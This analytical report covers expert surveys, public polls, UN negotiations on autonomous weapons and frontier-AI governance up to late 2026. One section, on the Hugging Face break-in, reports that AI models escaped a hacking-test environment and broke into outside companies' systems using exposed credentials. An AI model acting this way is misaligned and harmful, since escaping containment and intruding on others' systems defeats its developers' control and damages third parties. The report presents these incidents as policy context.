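Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the "unabashed sampling bias" of their study. They heard only from people who had signed, so they learned nothing about researchers who refused, including any who shared the concerns but disliked the proposed pause. MIT is overrepresented, three quarters of the emails produced no contribution, and the sample is far too small for percentages to mean much. Still, FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers before it published the letter, and these early signatories should have been among its most committed supporters. If even they did not expect a pause, most of the later expert signatories probably did not either.

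A prominent person's signature is good evidence that they want more caution and want others to know it, but weak evidence that they support the specific demand. This was still true in 2026, when a Google employee signed *Pacing the Frontier* while doubting that deliberate pacing would work. Longer texts make the problem worse because they contain more for each signatory to disagree with.

### Surveys of AI researchers

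Campaigners often cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the survey's best-known result, that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents had to assume that AI outperforming humans at all tasks already existed. The figure does not mean that 38% expected extinction, and it does not show how likely they thought such AI was.

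O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, from the summer of 2024, has 4,260 respondents. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or lost jobs (7.1%). Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. The survey counts that answer separately from existential risk, though it is close to what campaigners against superintelligence fear.

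The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. The 3% figure counts only researchers who put extinction first, and others may also take it seriously.

Neither figure is a reliable measure of the whole profession. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey, and their final sample is about 4% of those invited. They surveyed only in English, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, while most frontier models come from companies.

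O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers whether AI should advance as quickly as possible. About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Even so, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. The answers are old, as Tech Brew notes, because researchers gave them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

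O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The survey had 475 participants, two thirds of them academics and just over half from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

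The most recent survey comes closest to asking about a ban. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter would keep the present pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, combines the first two groups and correctly reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping. Most of that group, however, wanted only to slow down. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, a sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the survey does not establish that a majority of researchers want at least a slowdown.

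Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of the same researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Malicious use by people was the main danger of the next ten years for 37.9%, which Alliancy contrasts with a machine escaping control. Researchers with that priority might prefer restricting who can use dangerous systems over banning their development.

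Some researchers at the leading companies are much more alarmed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a similar figure for the next decade alone in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. They know the newest systems better than most academics do, but they chose to speak publicly, so their statements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

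### Whether expert support moves the public

Campaigners seek out famous scientists partly because they expect the public to listen to them, and a poll that FLI commissioned gives some support for this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 69% of Americans said that the sources they would trust most on AI safety included AI researchers and international bodies. But people can trust these sources without being persuaded by them.

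To test whether scientists' support for a ban affects public opinion, a pollster would need to tell only a random half of respondents that leading scientists supported one, then compare the two halves' answers. Ordinary polls cannot isolate this effect, even when they use a campaign's wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the text of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The gap could come from differences in population, date or recruitment method.

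The same paper includes a survey of people before and after a public event on AI risk at Harvard. This comes closer to measuring persuasion, though people who attend such an event are probably more interested in the subject than most.

### Polls on pauses and bans

Most of the polls that campaigners cite are American, and support for limits varies a good deal with the question. In FLI's own poll, 73% wanted robust regulation, as Hardin reports, and 64% wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe. FLI campaigns for such a delay, and the question's wording favoured that position, because respondents who disagreed had to accept superintelligence before scientists had agreed that it was safe.

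In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress, which has close ties to progressive politics, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. But Common Dreams describes the banned systems as able both to surpass human cognition and to resist attempts to shut them down. Few people would defend a system that resists being shut down, and some who back this ban might accept a superintelligence that didn't.

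A poll for Politico in the same month found much lower support. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Only about 7% were undecided in the Data for Progress poll, which accounts for much of the difference between the two. Party also mattered more than in the Data for Progress poll. People who had voted for the left in 2024 preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while those who had voted for the right were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. The poll took place while warnings from Anthropic employees were in the headlines, so some of the concern may not last.

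CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans who want caution wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pollster who offers only a pause or business as usual will count many of them as supporters of a pause.

Public First also polled five other countries, for a total of 12,407 respondents. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France and 45.1% for Germany. The site describes these as the shares who see risks in uncontrolled development, but its American figure of 47.7% matches the share who wanted a pause, so the other figures are probably also shares in favour of a pause. If so, support for a pause in these four countries is close to that in the United States, though the poll did not cover China.

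### Seven countries on national and international rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries, including China, whether they would rather have national or international AI rules. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each country, through the online panels of the survey company Dynata.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented packages of features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had an aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). A computer combined these features at random, so over thousands of choices the international proposals were no more likely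 than the national ones to have some other attractive feature. If people still picked the international proposals more often, the international level itself must have been the reason.

An advantage of this method is that respondents had to choose between two proposals, whereas in an ordinary poll they can say yes to safety, innovation and everything else.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points was by far the largest. The gaps between government and firms, and between international and national rules, were about three points each. The results also varied widely between countries.

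| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
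| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

China and the United States, whose consent matters most for a ban on frontier AI, were the only two countries in the survey without a preference for international rules. Neither public opposes regulation, and average support for it was highest in China. Respondents as a whole favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, but there Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences follow their country's competitive position.

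When respondents rated each proposal separately, even the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale on average, so a lack of preference for a feature did not mean opposition to it. A package of safety, government authority and international rules also did fairly well in China, Europe and the United States. Americans and Chinese people might well accept a treaty their governments had negotiated, but there is little sign that they would demand one.

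About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, but leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger. A more serious limitation here is that Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation in general. Respondents did not have to choose a ban, or accept one that would make their country lose money or a military advantage. People in China may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they prefer foreign rules to those of their own government.

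### Nine countries on military AI

Public opinion is less helpful to the campaign against autonomous weapons than the campaign's long history might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

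That last use had the lowest support in every country, as campaigners would expect. But its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). In the other eight countries, people on average leaned towards accepting it or were neutral. Jungherr and colleagues note that they described a defensive system, whereas the debate about autonomous weapons is mostly about offensive ones. They did not survey Russia, Israel, India or Ukraine, where opinion may be quite different.

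They also tested what predicts a person's support across all six uses. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a favourable view of military force. A moral objection to machines that kill on their own had almost no effect on overall support, though it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous system. People with this objection seem to apply it to that one use and not to military AI in general. This result helps campaigners who want a narrow ban, but is of little use to those who want wider limits.

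Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more likely to support its military use. These people may fear what AI could do in a rival's hands and want their own army to have it first, or they may simply regard AI as powerful in both good and bad ways. A single survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the first is, campaigners who stress how dangerous AI is may persuade some people to support a ban but lead others to support an arms race.

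### From a majority to a treaty

Public support has not determined AI policy so far. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the least popular policy package combined innovation, rules written by technology firms and national control. They consider this close to the current US approach, though US respondents also preferred safety and government authority.

Most of these pollsters also asked about something simpler than a treaty. An American who supports a pause in a September 2026 poll may be imagining a pause that China joins, or may not have thought about China. That person could oppose a pause that applied only to American companies, while someone who rejects a pause at home might support a treaty that also bound China. A useful question would state what the other country had promised, how inspectors would check and what would happen if it cheated.

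Governments do not simply follow majority opinion, even when it is strong and stable. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so a little over a third can block one. The Chinese leadership does not face competitive national elections, and the Chinese respondents preferred national rules anyway. In both countries, the people who would handle negotiations may not share the public's priorities. Across the seven countries, safety's advantage was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these.

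Experts in American foreign and security policy are also worried, but they do not expect much. In spring 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, began surveying national security practitioners. Almost half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department and more than a third in the State Department, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The wording is awkward, but it seems to mean that most thought the risk had already reached the highest level they would accept for the sake of that lead.

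The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how they expected governments to be managing AI by 2035. More than 80% predicted fragmented governance, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because officials who assume that other countries will set their own rules have less reason to spend years negotiating a common one.

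## The talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, longer than they have discussed any other use of AI that campaigners want to ban. The talks are the best record of how states act when most want a binding limit but several of the countries building the technology do not.

### From the first campaign to the expert group

Non-governmental organisations launched Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Autonomous weapons were on the UN's agenda by the end of that year, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. Informal meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began in Geneva in 2014. A group of governmental experts, whose delegates speak for their governments, first met in November 2017.

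The main division was clear at a session that ended on 1 September 2018. Many states wanted formal negotiations to begin the next year. Mercado Militar reports that Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents. The group recommended more non-binding talks.

In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles protect peaceful uses of the technology and name the CCW as an appropriate place to discuss the subject. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or create new legal duties, so states with opposite views on a treaty could all accept them.

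The members hold a review conference every five years, and at the sixth, in December 2021, most of them wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping them. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but the suggestion won little support. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

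In 2023, the expert group was given its next mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. It was supposed to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to a document the United Nations (2025) prepared for the members' meeting that year, but it took until September 2026.

Support for new law grew, partly because the demand became more moderate. In 2018, 26 states wanted a total ban. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 that wanted to ban some systems and restrict others, including China, which wanted rules only on use. By August 2026, 130 countries supported a binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Far fewer were ready to start negotiating on the expert group's text, with 42 in September 2025 and 76 a year later.

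### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" at the preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. The elements include a description of what makes a weapon autonomous, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime, and provisions on accountability. France's delegate said the report also confirmed a two-tier approach of prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest.

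The group reached consensus partly by cutting the text. Besides the references to design and development, it dropped ethical considerations and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Police and border forces mostly operate under other bodies of law, so an instrument with this scope would largely not cover them.

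Removing predictability from the text weakened it on the point that matters most to the ICRC, which wants to ban unpredictable weapons. In den Bosch said the measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Brazil's delegate was not satisfied, believing that the report did not even recognise an existing rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

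Some technical questions also remained open. The United States wanted more work on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. France wanted to discuss limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes again in December. The table's sources are the United Nations record of the committee vote for 2023, Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) for 2024, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*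 (2026) for the latest vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Against |
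| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | Not given | Against | Against | Not against | Not against | Against |

Vote totals hardly changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. In 2024 states asked for two days of consultations in New York, which 96 countries attended the following May. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that a small number of heavily armed states had insisted on cutting that resolution back. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' campaign still found it too modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 states called for the negotiations themselves, and that resolution won about as many votes as the milder ones had.

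The United States went from supporting the resolution in 2024 to opposing it in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. India moved the other way, from opposing the resolution to abstaining and then to not resisting it. Some of the countries with most reason to fear Russia also became less hesitant. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Of these six, only Poland abstained in 2025.

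### The Seventh Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

After the members' annual meeting in 2025, it seemed hard to find anyone willing to preside over the conference, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a newsletter by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually took the job.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the members start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners called for the members to negotiate a new protocol, or annex, to the convention within one year. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement.

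On Monday 16 November, Guterres urged the delegates by video to start negotiating. Russia then blocked the agenda by insisting that observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported this demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but under the consensus rule one objection was enough, and the session broke up. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the delegates had to continue informally, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that several formal meetings never took place.

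The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). Most other delegations wanted a stronger result sooner. About 100 states supported binding rules within a relatively short time, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 such states.

Reports disagree about the positions of some other states. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relies on The Guardian, lists both among the opponents of binding rules, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France's position was probably between the two. In September its delegate had said that France could support a mandate to negotiate but would accept a different mandate if it had consensus, and during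 the conference France sought support for a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions. Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

Head Topics reports that on Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks. They said the American delegates were unwilling to accept a binding treaty but were looking for a text that everyone could support. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because the members had shut several non-member states out of the negotiations.

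The delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. It avoided the disputed word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak reports that "develop" replaced it, while the Los Angeles Times reports that "elaborate" did. The change matters because states that negotiate a treaty have accepted that there should be one.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will work in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument covering how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The quarrels over procedure also used up the time for the conference's ordinary business, and the members never formally reviewed the convention and its existing protocols.

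Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The new mandate goes further than the earlier ones. The members agreed in 2021 to discuss possible measures and in 2023 to draft elements of an instrument, and they have now agreed to write the instrument itself.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which supports work on international law, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". On a binding limit, the campaigners' reading fits the facts better. The states that oppose binding rules made no promise to accept them later, and they can block a protocol in 2028 as they blocked negotiations in 2026. They can also weaken the instrument while the group drafts it, as they did with the elements.

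### The case against new rules

Russia's delegate argued at the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that nobody had given a convincing reason for more restrictions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control.

Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but doubt that it is specific enough. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. These duties are difficult to meet for a commander who does not know what a weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes this uncertainty central to its case for a protocol. Austria's delegate warned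 that without common rules each government would interpret the law differently, which Russia's position on human control would permit.

The argument that existing law is enough is also less convincing because the September report did not restate that law in full. Governments that already accept a rule against weapons with uncontrollable effects would lose nothing by restating it.

There is little evidence on whether autonomy would make war more or less deadly for civilians. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, according to KIOS, but people controlled those drones remotely, so the figure does not show whether software would choose targets better or worse than a human pilot. It is also unclear how common autonomous weapons are. The ICRC calls them "already a reality", while experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal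 weapons. Part of this disagreement comes from the broad definition, which can include a weapon that a human supervises.

For years, sceptics could also object that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. The September report includes a description that answers much of this objection, and the US delegate welcomed it as something that had "long eluded us". Italy's delegate noted that the wording was broad enough to refine later, so exactly which weapons it covers is still open. The United States now says that the group needs more meetings, a mandate of several years and perhaps specialised subgroups to work out how the law applies. India also asked for enough time, and for rules that would not stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research.

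Mexico and New Zealand replied that states had already identified their disagreements and should settle them by negotiating. This is a reasonable answer, because treaty negotiators have to agree on definitions anyway, but a state that doesn't want a treaty can always raise another question to study first.

The objection that rivals would cheat is harder to answer. It arises because weapons whose autonomy depends on software are difficult to inspect, though neither Russia nor the United States raised it in its September statement. A government that kept to the rules could lose a battle to one that only appeared to. Singapore's delegate made the related point that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed outside it.

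One reply is that most of the law of war has the same weakness. Armies accept the duty to spare civilians without inspectors in their command posts, and other governments judge their conduct afterwards. But an army gives up less by obeying this duty than by forgoing a faster weapon that its enemy may have.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that criminal groups and other non-state actors could easily buy or build autonomous weapons, according to KIOS. Such groups would ignore a treaty, but governments could use one to restrict the sale of weapons and components to them. Powerful states therefore have their own reasons to cooperate with rivals on export controls, though not necessarily to limit their own arsenals.

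### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting, and their documents are voluntary. States that dislike binding rules can use the summits to show what they would accept instead.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more practical "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but declined to sign. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

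The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments at the Spanish summit faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries that accept none. The United States and China refused to sign the declaration even though it was voluntary. This suggests that at least one of them is wary not only of legal obligations but also of the declaration's content, or of any joint commitment on military AI.

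The same pattern appears in other General Assembly votes from December 2025. The United States, Russia and Israel were among five states that voted against a resolution on military AI in general, although it only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. Another resolution, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems, passed by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States voted against it even though it had agreed with China on that principle the year before.

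### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Supporters of a treaty can seek negotiations without waiting for Russia and the United States. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general then writes to all the others. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128 members) agrees, the secretary-general convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots explains. By September 2026, 70 members supported negotiations, so there may be enough votes. At the preparatory meeting, Panama suggested exploring this option.

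Article 8 makes it easier to start negotiations than to finish them. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, and the article requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner, so opponents could attend and claim a right to block the result.

The General Assembly does not require consensus. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that drafted it. A majority there could vote to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, and all 193 UN members could take part. Like-minded states could also write a treaty on their own, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions.

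However, some of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October would not join the campaigners in taking the talks outside the CCW. South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen the divisions between states. South Korea wanted to keep all the major states in the process, India opposed parallel sets of rules, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Russia has an obvious interest in keeping the talks in the CCW, where it can block decisions, but South Africa does not share that interest.

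China is probably the most important state that supporters of a treaty could lose by negotiating outside the CCW. It backs further rules within the CCW and has not voted against any of the resolutions on autonomous weapons. In November, the US delegation said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of these weapons that week. If China stayed out of a treaty made elsewhere, the United States would have even less reason to join.

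A treaty without the leading military powers would still have some value. Its members would bind their own armies and could refuse to export the weapons or their components, and companies might find it harder to justify making them. But most of the countries that proposed negotiations in November do not build the most advanced systems, and a country that feels threatened may leave a treaty its enemy has rejected. In December 2025 several members of the landmine convention reportedly intended to withdraw.

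Leaving the CCW would therefore be the surest way to get a binding treaty, but a poor way to restrain Russia, the United States or Israel in the near future. Nothing in the new mandate prevents supporters from starting to prepare a separate treaty while the expert group works. Some reluctant governments might accept binding rules in 2028 if the alternative were a stricter treaty written without them. Russia is unlikely to do so, since it says it sees no need for new restrictions.

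## Superintelligence and frontier AI at the United Nations and in parliaments

Governments have spent far less time on frontier AI than on autonomous weapons, and they have not opened negotiations on banning any of it. Since 2023 they have held four summits and created two bodies at the UN, and in September 2026 leaders and ministers from 20 countries called for tighter control. The proposals to ban superintelligence have come from individual lawmakers.

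### The AI summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that encourages developers of frontier AI to be transparent and accountable, according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*. They committed to little more than working towards "shared agreement and responsibility" on the risks and meeting again. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that binding rules were not among the summit's goals and that Sunak thought governments should not rush to regulate AI before they understood it.

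At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals on severe AI risks in time for the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* does not list China among the signatories. However, a Chinese company was among the 16 that made voluntary pledges in Seoul.

The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to other subjects, and its text lists science, solutions built on open AI models, and policy standards as its main principles (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). China, France and India were among the 58 countries that signed, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the United States and Britain refused. Tech Monitor reports that Britain cited national security and a lack of clarity about global governance. Bletchley's was the only one of these first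 three texts that both the United States and China signed.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the four has produced a binding limit on AI.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The summits left out most of the world's governments. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members agreed to create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that would include all of them. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to the United Nations, its purpose is to discuss cooperation and share what countries have learned. Safety is only one of its four themes, alongside AI's social and economic effects, access for poorer countries, and human rights, including human oversight of AI.

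The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it could help campaigners find out whether governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America would support limits or see them as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

The second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence, with Yoshua Bengio as co-chair. On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. The panel needs their help because companies often know about dangerous behaviour in their models months before anyone else.

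### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills. The models had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details on other services, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* puts the number of these services at four.

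Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and a testing partner had apparently misunderstood each other and left the models connected to the internet. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar error. Better procedures might have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's incident is more troubling because its models got past barriers the company had built to contain them.

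These disclosures worried politicians who had paid little attention to warnings about superintelligence. The models were far from superintelligent, but they had acted outside their developers' control and against other people's interests, as campaigners feared a superintelligence would do on a larger scale.

### The company heads ask for "pacing"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators full access. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called fears about AI overblown (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). But two of Amodei's main competitors agreed with him. Sam Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (The Jakarta Post, *AI regulation is becoming a question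 of national security*, 2026).

In Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in. Opening a House of Lords debate a week later, Lord Hunt urged the British government to act on that statement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Hunt wanted a government to try to organise the pause because Hassabis's promise required nothing of him until somebody did.

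Amodei published a second essay in November with principles for legislation. The principles include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

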